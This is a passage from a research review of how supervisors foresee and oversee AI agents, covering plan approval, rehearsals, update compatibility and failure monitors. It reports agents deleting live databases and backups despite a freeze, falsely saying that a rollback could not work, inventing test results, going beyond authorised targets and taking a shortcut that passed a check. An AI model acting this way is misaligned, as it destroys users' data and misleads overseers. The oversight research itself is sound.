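An unfamiliar method with a good check can be safer than a familiar one without a check. Suppose that rebuilding the records from the log of changes goes wrong on 20 per cent of attempts, but the agent works on a separate copy and a check catches 99 per cent of faulty results. Staff then receive bad records in 0.2 per cent of cases. If ordinary copying goes wrong on 2 per cent of attempts but writes directly to the live database without a check, staff receive bad records ten times as often.

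None of this works for an action that takes effect immediately. By the time anyone could have checked the PocketOS agent's deletion, it had already caused damage. The same command run in a test copy would have been odd but harmless. Before allowing an unfamiliar method, a supervisor should therefore ask what it will have changed by the time anyone can check the result.

### When the agent changes

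Experience with an agent helps a supervisor predict it only while the agent stays the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If elderly patients are a tenth of the total, the new version could be wrong about one in five of them.

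The researchers tested the effect with their assembly-line game and its AI adviser, Marvin. Workers judged 150 objects, and after the 75th an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For some workers, the update added no new kind of error. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small ones. For other workers, the updated Marvin got some objects wrong that it had previously got right.

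The workers did better after the compatible update, but after the incompatible one they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn its failures.

The game's payments (4 cents for accepting good advice, minus 16 for accepting bad advice, nothing for declining) show how an improvement could do this. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed earned an average of $0.8\times 4=3.2$ cents per object. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects that the worker still trusts, and the average drops to

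$$0.65\times 4-0.15\times 16=0.2\ \text{cents}.$$

Once the worker has learned the new pattern perfectly, the average is 3.4 cents per object, so the better Marvin adds only 0.2 cents. Each object judged on the old expectations costs 3 cents. With 75 objects left, the worker would have to learn the whole new pattern within four of them to come out ahead. A longer game would leave more objects over which to recover the losses.

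Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}.$$

They then trained prediction programs on 200 past cases and again on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit and deaths in hospital. The second versions were more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary training does not reward a new version for getting the same cases right as the old one, so the researchers added a penalty for errors on those cases. Up to a point this raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more.

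The score can be high even when the system has changed in a way that matters. In the hospital example, $C$ could be $93/95$, or nearly 0.98, and the doctor would still be wrong to trust the system on elderly patients. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by fitting the retraining to individual users. This improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 per cent on average, and by up to 300 per cent for some users.

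Recent language models can change just as sharply between versions. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor, so although a supervisor has less overreach to catch, reading the reasoning is a less reliable way to catch it. In Young's experiment, the newer DeepSeek model acknowledged hints in 89.9 per cent of cases and the older one in 74.8 per cent, so how much a supervisor should trust an agent's stated reasons also depends on the version. Neither comparison measured how quickly supervisors adjust.

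An agent that learns from its user can start behaving differently without a new version being released. Suppose the administrator corrects the phone-number fault, and the agent saves a note to store numbers as text. The next month it stores invoice totals as text too, and the accounting software can no longer add them up. The correction was right, but the agent generalised it too far. Adapting to a user can therefore make an agent less predictable, even when the user asked for the change. Martinez and colleagues' result suggests that fitting a system to one person can preserve what that person relies on, but they studied planned retraining. A developer can measure compatibility before releasing a retrained system, whereas usually no one runs such a test on an agent's own notes.

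### Which remedy fits which failure

A supervisor who misidentifies the problem may try the wrong solution. More information helps when a plan is hidden, but it would not have helped Redmond.

| Why the supervisor can't foresee the agent's course | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| The plan or its reasons are hidden | A display of the plan, its reasons and projected outcomes | Watching only the finished result |
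| The stated reasons are false | Changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the choice changes | A longer explanation |
| There is too much to read | A short list of the steps that nobody can undo | The complete log |
| The plan is unfamiliar | A trial on a copy, a check of the result, or practice with the method | More detail about the same plan |
| The agent has changed | Notice of the change, and a rerun of familiar tasks | The record of its old behaviour |

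Only some of these remedies have direct experimental support. Mercado and colleagues tested the display, and Bansal and colleagues tested compatible updates. The short list of irreversible steps is a reasonable inference from how long plans take to read. The list also needs to come from an independent source, such as a program that scans the agent's commands, because an agent that misreports its reasons may also leave out a step.

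Which jobs the administrator reruns matters more than how many. If an update changes an agent's behaviour on 5 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 20 will show no change about 36 per cent of the time. The administrator would do better to rerun the few jobs where a change would do the most harm, such as one with phone numbers, one with invoice totals and one in which another team still needs the old tables.

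If a plan is both hidden and unfamiliar, the supervisor should first get to see it, because nobody can tell whether a plan is strange until they have read it. If the administrator then reads the plan to rebuild the records from the log and doesn't recognise it, asking the agent for more reasons will mostly give them more to read. They would learn more from a trial on last month's data, compared with the company's existing records, as long as the agent then follows the same plan on the live database.

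## How a supervisor falls back from anticipating to reacting

A trial on old data is possible only before the real job starts. If the administrator first sees the strange plan at one in the morning, when the agent is already working on the live database, they have to make sense of it while the work continues, which takes time they had meant to spend looking ahead.

### How one surprise can lead to others

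The differences between Hollnagel's four control modes suggest how a supervisor could slide from an orderly mode into a less orderly one:

1. The agent does something the supervisor did not foresee.
2. The supervisor works out what it means while the agent carries on.
3. With less time left, the supervisor checks results less thoroughly.
4. The supervisor plans only the next step or two.
5. Events that a longer plan would have covered now come as surprises, and each of them needs a diagnosis too.

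Suppose the administrator plans to compare the copied records with the originals at 2 a.m., then estimate when the disk will fill up and make a backup before the agent needs the space. But at 1 a.m. the log shows the agent splitting the customer table into 40 pieces, which it has never done before. The administrator investigates for 50 minutes and finds that the split is harmless, because the agent is only saving memory.

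Ten minutes are left before the planned check, and another team's job has raised an alert. The administrator counts the copied records instead of comparing them. The total is right, so they don't notice that the phone numbers have lost their zeros. They also put off estimating disk space. At twenty to three the disk is full and the agent starts deleting old tables. The administrator could have predicted this at one o'clock from how fast the disk was filling. Now they have to diagnose it while the agent deletes the original phone numbers.

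The surprise that started the supervisor's shift from anticipating to reacting did no damage itself. An unfamiliar but valid method can start this shift as easily as an error can, because the supervisor has to investigate before they know which it is.

A short calculation shows when the slide feeds on itself. Let $\lambda$ be the number of events per hour that need the administrator's attention, $f$ the share they have foreseen and prepared for, and $\tau$ the hours it takes to diagnose each of the others. If prepared events take almost no time, diagnosis takes up a share

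$$\lambda(1-f)\tau$$

of the night. With four events an hour and 20 minutes per diagnosis, an administrator who has foreseen half of them spends two thirds of the time on diagnosis and can use the rest to look ahead. If they foresee only a fifth, the share is 107 per cent. They can't keep up, and they have no time to improve their forecasts. Pausing the agent breaks the cycle, because it stops most new events from arriving.

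### Airline crews after unexpected failures

The closest evidence for this sequence comes from pilots. Woltjer and colleagues put airline crews of a captain and a first officer in a simulated Boeing 747 about to land. A change in the wind forced the crews to break off the approach. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set. Then birds struck the aircraft, stopping one engine and damaging two others. The crews had to get the engines under control and prepare another approach largely at the same time.

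Three industry experts scored each crew by the share of desirable actions it carried out, from a list of seven for managing the engines and eight for the second approach. Two researchers judged the control mode of nine of the twelve crews from how much time each crew seemed to have, how it evaluated events and what it based its decisions on.

| Crew | Control mode, engines | Score | Control mode, second approach | Score |
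|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
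| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crews in more orderly modes generally scored higher. The three crews that managed the engines in a tactical or strategic mode averaged 62 per cent, and the other six averaged 34 per cent.

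The descriptions of individual crews are more informative than the averages. Crew 5 discussed the engines for so long without deciding that it had too little time left to act. This resembles the second step of the mechanism, in which diagnosis uses up the time. Crew 12 acted immediately with little evaluation and then turned early towards the runway, which left it too little time for the engines. Woltjer and colleagues say the crew created this situation for itself. Crews 1, 6 and 10 instead made time before they decided. All the crews met the same failures, so the shortage of time was partly their own doing.

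A crew could also recover from a poor mode. Crew 11 handled the engines badly but was among the best on the second approach, where it began by reacting, then gained time and planned further ahead. Crew 8 got the same engine score as the mostly strategic crew 10 by acting quickly from habit with little discussion. Habit may be enough when a failure calls for a response that pilots have practised.

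These results have serious limits. Woltjer and colleagues chose the nine crews because their scores were near the top or bottom of the range, which makes a relationship look stronger than it would among all twelve. The researchers assigned the modes by judgment, and there is no statistical test. The two measures also overlap, because the experts gave crews points for reviewing their options and discussing the risks of the approach, and the researchers would count the same discussion as detailed evaluation when assigning a mode. Each mode describes a whole phase of the flight, so we can't tell from the table whether poor planning came before the surprises or after them.

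The second experiment looked more directly at how far ahead crews planned. They took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330. An engine's oil overheated, and then lightning damaged the engine thrust controls and left the automatic thrust working only in some modes. The experiment's designers invented this last failure, so the crews couldn't find it in any manual. A storm was approaching Amsterdam, and the weather was better at other airports.

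Of the nine crews with published scores, four did well on the experts' six items about anticipation, and all of them landed in Brussels. They gathered information early about what would affect the rest of the flight and chose an airport sooner. The other five headed back to Amsterdam, though one diverted to Brussels after two attempts to land. Some of the five became preoccupied with the engines, the descent and the nearby weather. They discussed where to land only when close to Amsterdam, and the bad weather there was another surprise. Others quickly chose Amsterdam on little information, without considering alternatives.

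One of the six items was avoiding a landing at Amsterdam, so the Brussels crews got a point for their destination alone. Without that item, the Brussels crews carried out three to five of the remaining five actions and the other crews two or three, so the groups still differ, but less clearly.

The crews that returned to Amsterdam kept planning. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, they carried out about 14 planning activities and the Brussels crews about 13. But the Amsterdam group also took about 13 direct actions, compared with 4 in the Brussels group. Later they had 90 planning activities to the Brussels group's 23, over a longer period. Most of their planning was for the next few minutes. Similarly, an administrator who answers every alert within a minute may feel well in control without having thought about the disk.

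Woltjer and colleagues found these strategies only after refining their method several times, and their first graphs of short-term and long-term planning showed no clear pattern. So the contrast is a good hypothesis to test on new crews, but it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

### Moving and waiting

People can also react in an orderly way when information reaches them late. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell had people operate a mechanical hand that responded to them only after a delay. They didn't steer it continuously. They made a short move, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and then made the next one. This kept their work accurate but made it slow. If a task needs $N$ moves of $m$ seconds each and the delay is $d$ seconds, it takes roughly

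$$T = N(m+d).$$

Twenty two-second moves take 40 seconds without a delay and 100 seconds with a delay of three seconds.

The strategy works because the hand stays where it is while the operator waits, whereas a fire keeps spreading. In *Dynamic Decision Making* (1991), Berndt Brehmer and Robert Allard had people play a fire chief who sent units to fight simulated forest fires. Participants did much worse when the units' reports arrived late. They could have compensated by letting the units decide more for themselves, since the units could see the current state of the fire, but they made little use of this option.

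If an agent stops after each table until the administrator has looked, it resembles the hand, and the administrator can move and wait, losing only time. If it carries on, it resembles the fire. The administrator is then reacting to a database that has already changed, and the earlier calculation in terms of $\varphi^{\tau}$ applies. Brehmer and Allard's result also suggests that a supervisor who gets information late may do better to give an agent more freedom within good standing instructions, so more autonomy for the agent doesn't by itself mean that the supervisor has lost control.

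### Users who interrupt instead of approving

Many people who work with coding agents give them more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often. They interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, the periods from when Claude starts working until it stops, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

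These users may have lost the ability or the will to anticipate, so they no longer consider an action before it happens and step in only once something has gone wrong. Anthropic favours the interpretation that they have learned where their attention is useful, so they let routine actions go ahead and watch for moments when they need to intervene.

The figures fit both readings, because a supervisor will interrupt more if they have stopped looking ahead or if they have learned to recognise trouble. The comparison may not follow the same people over time, so users who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. A turn without approval prompts may also contain more work, and so more to interrupt.

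Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that users stepped in 32 per cent of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users could probably have given some of the missing context at the start if they had foreseen the need for it. But writing down everything an agent might need takes a lot of work, and many users may sensibly wait to see what it lacks.

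How much users lose when they stop approving commands depends on how well they were checking them before. Approval is in principle a form of feedforward, because the user sees a command before it runs, but users often approve without predicting what the command will do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does little to prove that users are not checking. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that check the default for most of its subscribers.

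Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since the check lets its agents work longer without a person. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Still, the gap is too large for moderately more careful users to close. Users also aren't careless about everything they approve. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a task. They seem to put more effort into looking ahead when a decision covers a whole task than when it covers one command among hundreds.

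*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports how 17 experienced software developers work with agents, and their accounts support the delegation reading. Many of them did a good deal of feedforward work before a run. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, but they used a good deal of feedback afterwards, checking the result, sometimes line by line.

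The developers' habits may not suit longer jobs. They could ignore a running agent because they had given it small tasks, and when they did notice trouble, correcting the agent midway often failed. One said that giving the agent the right context didn't get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting loses little after five minutes, but it is a serious setback at four in the morning when staff need the database at eight. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025.

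For short coding tasks, sensible delegation seems the better explanation. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files. This explanation may not hold for supervisors of long runs that change live systems, and the usage data contain little information about them.

### Losing the habit of looking ahead

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had seen one harmless request after another, and nothing had surprised them or put them behind. So a supervisor can check less carefully because an unpredictable agent uses up their time, or because an agent has been so predictable that they have stopped reading.

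Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that something similar happens over months. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when the machine fails. An administrator who has let an agent do every database move for two years may no longer know which columns usually cause trouble. They will then be worse at foreseeing a fault and slower to diagnose one.

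Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could change the agents. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor's forecasts worse.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions, often as part of a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Developers who split up tasks and write lists of forbidden deletions have already adapted. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older automation, self-reports and tasks such as essay writing. It makes a loss of skill plausible,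 but it doesn't measure whether supervisors of agents forecast worse after a year than at the start.

To help find out, an organisation could follow one of their suggestions and plant known errors in an agent's work, then record whether the supervisor catches them. This could also distinguish between the two readings of the usage data, because users who have become selective should still catch errors that matter, even if they approve nearly everything else.

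### What a reaction depends on

A supervisor who has stopped forecasting the agent's next step still needs expectations about the work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied this in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its ordinary tasks. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it during the run and steering it beforehand. They argue that to intervene in time, a supervisor must know the system, see enough of what it does and have real control over it.

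In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those, but the agent used a single fly to stand for the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. Nobody had foreseen this shortcut, and the researchers discovered it only when they went back over how the agent had reached its answer.

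For another task, a researcher called Ryo used a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo can catch errors this way without predicting which commands the agent will run, but only because Ryo knows how flies walk. The graph still looks right if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, which can happen when it moves data between two programming languages.

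Steering also had drawbacks. The team debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data or to spell out the method. In one small trial, an agent did slightly better with the long instructions but used more tokens, so the run cost more. A supervisor who anticipated everything would also have done much of the work already, and Passi and Singh add that very detailed instructions put an unreasonable burden on the person writing them.

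Even a timely reaction can fail if the supervisor relies on the agent to diagnose the problem. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show every proposed change before making it. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

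Lemkin had acted in advance, but his instructions could prevent the deletion only if the agent obeyed them. When they failed, he had to find out what could be saved. The agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work, and he later recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records that the agent had also reportedly invented test results and data. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew better and would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

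After the forecast failed, the agent that had caused the fault also supplied the diagnosis. Replit's description of its rollback, quoted by The Stack, covered database changes but referred to the "development environment", so a user could reasonably have been unsure whether it applied to live data. A supervisor needs to know before a run what they can undo and how, and needs a way to check the damage without relying on the agent.

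### When reacting is the better choice

If a supervisor can undo an agent's actions cheaply, trying to foresee each one is often a waste of effort. Let $a$ be the time it takes to review an action beforehand, $p$ the probability that the action is harmful, $q$ the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and $U$ the time it takes to repair the harm afterwards. Reviewing pays when

$$qpU > a.$$

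Suppose a review takes ten seconds and one command in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful command saves time only if the average repair takes more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the average repair would have to take more than 20 hours. A programmer who can restore yesterday's files in five minutes should therefore let the agent work and check the result, but should not let it delete customer records that have no backup, because they could not be restored.

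Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For this estimate, Claude judged single actions out of context, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. If the rate is roughly the same for the overnight job, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will take about eight irreversible ones. An administrator could study those eight carefully and react to the other 992.

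Undoing an error has to be easy in practice as well as in principle. Somebody has to notice the error while the old version still exists, but PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database. Restoring an old version can also wipe out good work done since, and a correction may not reach everyone who has used the wrong data. If a new database goes live at eight with faulty phone numbers, the administrator can correct the records by nine but can't undo the calls staff have already made to the wrong people.

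Small harms can also add up before anyone sees a pattern. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves each message, she gains little from having the agent. If she reads only a monthly summary, she may learn too late that it has turned away every student who asked for a meeting. She could reverse any one of those refusals in a minute, but by then the students may have gone elsewhere. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervisors of such agents have to do more of their work before the agent runs, by setting out what it should respect and when it must ask. Their argument is philosophical, with no experiment, but it identifies a kind of harm that supervisors could miss if they considered only how hard each action is to undo.

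### A causal claim without a direct test

None of these studies tested whether an unpredictable agent causes its supervisor to plan less far ahead. The pilots faced failing engines and bad weather, but their automation mostly behaved as usual. Anthropic recorded what users did, but not what they expected. The developers and biologists described their work without comparing a predictable agent with an unpredictable one.

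The link from lack of time to less orderly control is the best tested, because Feigh and colleagues set the time limits in their airline-scheduling experiment. But they relied on participants' ratings of their own control mode, and the experiment involved no AI agent.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by having database administrators supervise simulated moves by one of two agents that make the same faults at the same times. One agent would do its harmless steps in the same order on every run, and the other would vary the order. Every half hour, the researchers would pause the simulation and ask the administrators what the agent would do in the next ten minutes and in the next two hours. If the mechanism is right, administrators supervising the varying agent should look less far ahead and miss more of the faults. But those supervising the steady agent could instead miss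 more because nothing had kept them alert, as may have happened to the testers who stopped reading after 50 harmless requests.

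## Plan approval, previews and fixed limits

If an unpredictable agent does make its supervisor plan less far ahead, developers can restore some of that foresight in several ways. They can have the agent announce a plan, rehearse its work or warn of trouble. They can also restrict what it can do, train it to follow fixed rules, or design a screen that suits a supervisor who is short of time. These remedies differ in how well they deal with random behaviour and with opaque and novel plans.

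| Remedy | Random behaviour | Opaque plan | Novel plan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Helps only if something holds the agent to the plan | Helps if the plan is true and short enough to read | Helps little | Time to read and edit |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Helps if the live run repeats the same commands | Reveals effects, not reasons | Helps | A second run and a realistic copy |
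| Early warning | Helps mostly near the end | May help | Uncertain | False alarms |
| Fixed limits | Help | Help | Help, for effects that somebody thought to limit | Blocked or unfinished work |
| Trained rules | Help where the agent obeys them | Help a little | Help where a rule applies | Bad results where the rule doesn't fit |
| Screens for several control modes | Help the supervisor respond | Help if they show the plan | Help little | Design work and switching |

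### Plans shown before execution

Many coding agents now have a plan mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back or accept it. A user who accepts it can review each edit or let a second AI model check the agent's actions instead. If the second model does the checking, the plan may be the last thing the user reads before the work is finished.

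xAI's *Plan Mode*, a page of instructions for its coding agent, recommends planning first when requirements are unclear or a change will affect a lot of code, and skipping it for renaming and obvious bug fixes. That seems sensible, because a plan is worth reading only if the reader might change something. A database administrator who reads before midnight that the agent will delete each old table after copying it can protect the three o'clock report. But the plan will probably not mention that the agent stores phone numbers as numbers.

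Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, plans its work with the user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system asks about anything unclear and then lists its steps in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and nothing runs until they accept it. If the system later needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again. This warns the supervisor before the system departs from the agreed plan, much like the emergency blinkers in the example by Klein, Woods and colleagues. However, if the system needs approval in the middle of the night, the work may stop until somebody answers.

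The plans were short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. The administrator would learn nothing about deletions from a two-step plan to copy the records and check them.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 162 questions with a language model playing the user. Success rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent when the simulated user knew how a person had solved each question. But this user could also help during the run, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from planning. In a separate study with 12 people, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences. Several found that the system followed its plans faithfully, while others complained that it ignored their changes.

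### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested more directly whether people can judge an agent's plan. They had 248 online participants work with an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran. About half of both those who could edit the plan and those who couldn't were able to check and correct each action during the run.

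Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed. One flawed plan had two currency transactions in a single step, and the assistant missed one of them because it turned each step into one action.

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted correct and flawed ones equally often, 87 per cent of the time on average. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look right, and one participant wrote that there was no room for improvement.

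Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, though, because the plan could still lead to a correct outcome. The flawed credit card plan did so in 78 per cent of runs when the assistant worked without help. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, yet only 6 per cent of unassisted runs succeeded, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all cases with a high-quality plan, about a third still ended in a wrong result, so approving a plan lets the user predict only part of the assistant's work.

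Editing had mixed effects.

| What participants could change | Success, currency exchange (flawed plan) | Success, alarm setting (correct plan) | Average success, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 95% | 54% |
| The plan | 10% | 75% | 47% |
| The actions | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Both | 13% | 82% | 56% |

People repaired some flawed plans and damaged some good ones, and the averages don't differ significantly. Those who could edit plans also reported more mental demand and frustration.

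The participants in He's study had no special knowledge of these tasks. The operators in the transparency experiment by Mercado and colleagues judged plans better, probably because they knew things the agent didn't. An administrator who knows which reports use the old tables is more like those operators, but may be no better than He's participants at judging a plan to rebuild the records in an unfamiliar way.

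### Whether agents keep to their plans

Even a good plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured plan fidelity by having three language models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. The agent could see the plan throughout but was not forced to follow it. A run counted as faithful if the agent completed every checkable step in the announced order, even if it took extra actions in between.

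These are the shares of faithful runs for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B.

| Type of task | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chores in a simulated household (ALFWorld) | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |

Part of the decline comes from the strictness of the measure. If an agent follows each step 80 per cent of the time, it will follow a whole five-step plan 33 per cent of the time and a nine-step plan 13 per cent of the time. The measure is also noisy, since the automatic checker agreed only modestly with human judges on whether a run had followed its plan, and the judges agreed with each other about as little. Still, an administrator can't rely on a ten-step plan to predict what the agent will do overnight.

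*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that developers give to coding agents, using 21,120 runs with four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Skipping the step may be good judgement, but it would surprise a supervisor who expected the agent to follow the plan.

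Their compliance score combines three fractions: the share of planned phases the agent carries out ($c$), the share in the right order ($o$), and the share of the phases it uses that belong to the plan ($f$). The score is

$$PC=(c\cdot o\cdot f)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose the database agent plans to copy, check and delete, but actually copies, deletes and checks. It has carried out all three phases and added none, and two of the three are in the right relative order, so its score is $(1\times\tfrac23\times1)^{1/3}$, or 0.87. That seems high, given that the agent deleted the originals before checking the copies. A supervisor needs to know how faithfully the agent followed the plan on the steps that matter, and an average can hide this.

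Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and raised success rates. But they also found that an incomplete plan could be worse than no plan, so a supervisor who removes a step to make the plan easier to read may make the agent perform worse.

Software can also enforce a plan. Oota and colleagues built programs that hand the agent one part of its plan at a time. With the model DeepSeek-V4, a program that divided the job into subgoals and assigned each to a separate worker raised success on household chores from 48 to 84 per cent, and on WebArena from 47 to 54 per cent. A complete plan with no revisions is the most useful form for anticipating what the agent will do, but it raised success on chores only to 56 per cent and lowered it on WebArena to 37 per cent. Holding an agent to a fixed plan can therefore limit random departures from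 the plan, but it can also lower its success where it needs to adapt to what it finds.

### Previews of consequences

A plan lists steps, but the supervisor must work out their effects. Engineers tried to show such effects long before software agents existed. In remote operation, a predictive display simulates how a distant machine will respond to a command and shows the result immediately, usually as a drawing over the delayed video. In 1993, German engineers used such a simulation to control ROTEX, a robot arm on the Space Shuttle, from the ground despite a delay of several seconds.

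The display removes most of the waiting that Ferrell observed with the mechanical hand. Twenty two-second moves with a three-second delay took 100 seconds in the earlier calculation. With a perfect prediction, the operator waits only once, at the end:

$$T = Nm+d = 20\times 2+3 = 43\ \text{seconds}.$$

If the prediction is wrong for four of the moves, and each of those needs one more move and wait, the total is 63 seconds. So even a preview that is sometimes wrong can save time, provided the operator can correct the errors. The preview depends on a good model of the machine, which is easier to build for a robot arm than for a language model.

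Dry runs do something similar for software. Terraform, a program that companies use to set up servers, can list everything it would create, change or destroy before it does so. It can also save the list and later make exactly those changes, but it won't make them if its record of the servers has changed since the list was saved. Plan approval for agents usually lacks this link between what the supervisor approved and what then happens.

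An agent can't produce such a list by itself, because its later commands depend on what it finds. But the administrator could let it move a copy of the database in the afternoon, and would see at once that the phone numbers had lost their zeros. If the agent then starts afresh on the live database, it may do things in a different order. Recording the commands from the rehearsal and replaying them is safer because it removes the agent's randomness, though the replay can still fail if the live records have changed since the copy was made.

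Rehearsal also lets the administrator check the result of a novel plan. One of Oota and colleagues' programs does this by having the agent carry out about three different plans separately, after which an AI judge picks the run that looks best. With DeepSeek-V4, this raised success on household chores to 92 per cent. With a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time and did worse than the program with subgoals. The judge may pick the wrong run, and the method requires about three runs instead of one.

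He and colleagues suggest that people could look at a simulated run before deciding whether to step in, but they didn't test this. Success rates also don't measure how often a live run matches its simulation, which a supervisor would need to know. A company could measure this by simulating twenty jobs and comparing the deletions in each simulation with those in the live run.

Some effects don't show up on a copy. Staff won't phone the people listed in a test database, and an email that the agent only simulates sending gets no reply. The preview is therefore more accurate for changes to data than for the reactions of people and outside systems.

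### Early warnings from a partly completed run

A supervisor who can't foresee the whole run may still get a warning that it is going wrong. Several recent monitors are designed to predict failure from the first part of a run. The web-agent monitor in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) learns from the first critical error that the agent never corrects, since a run that ends badly may have been fine before that error.

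Published scores for how well such monitors separate failed runs from successful ones are often between 0.85 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that a monitor can score this well just by recognising hard tasks. In one example, an agent solved one programming task nine times in ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that uses only each task's known failure rate scores 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though it can't tell which attempts at either task will fail.

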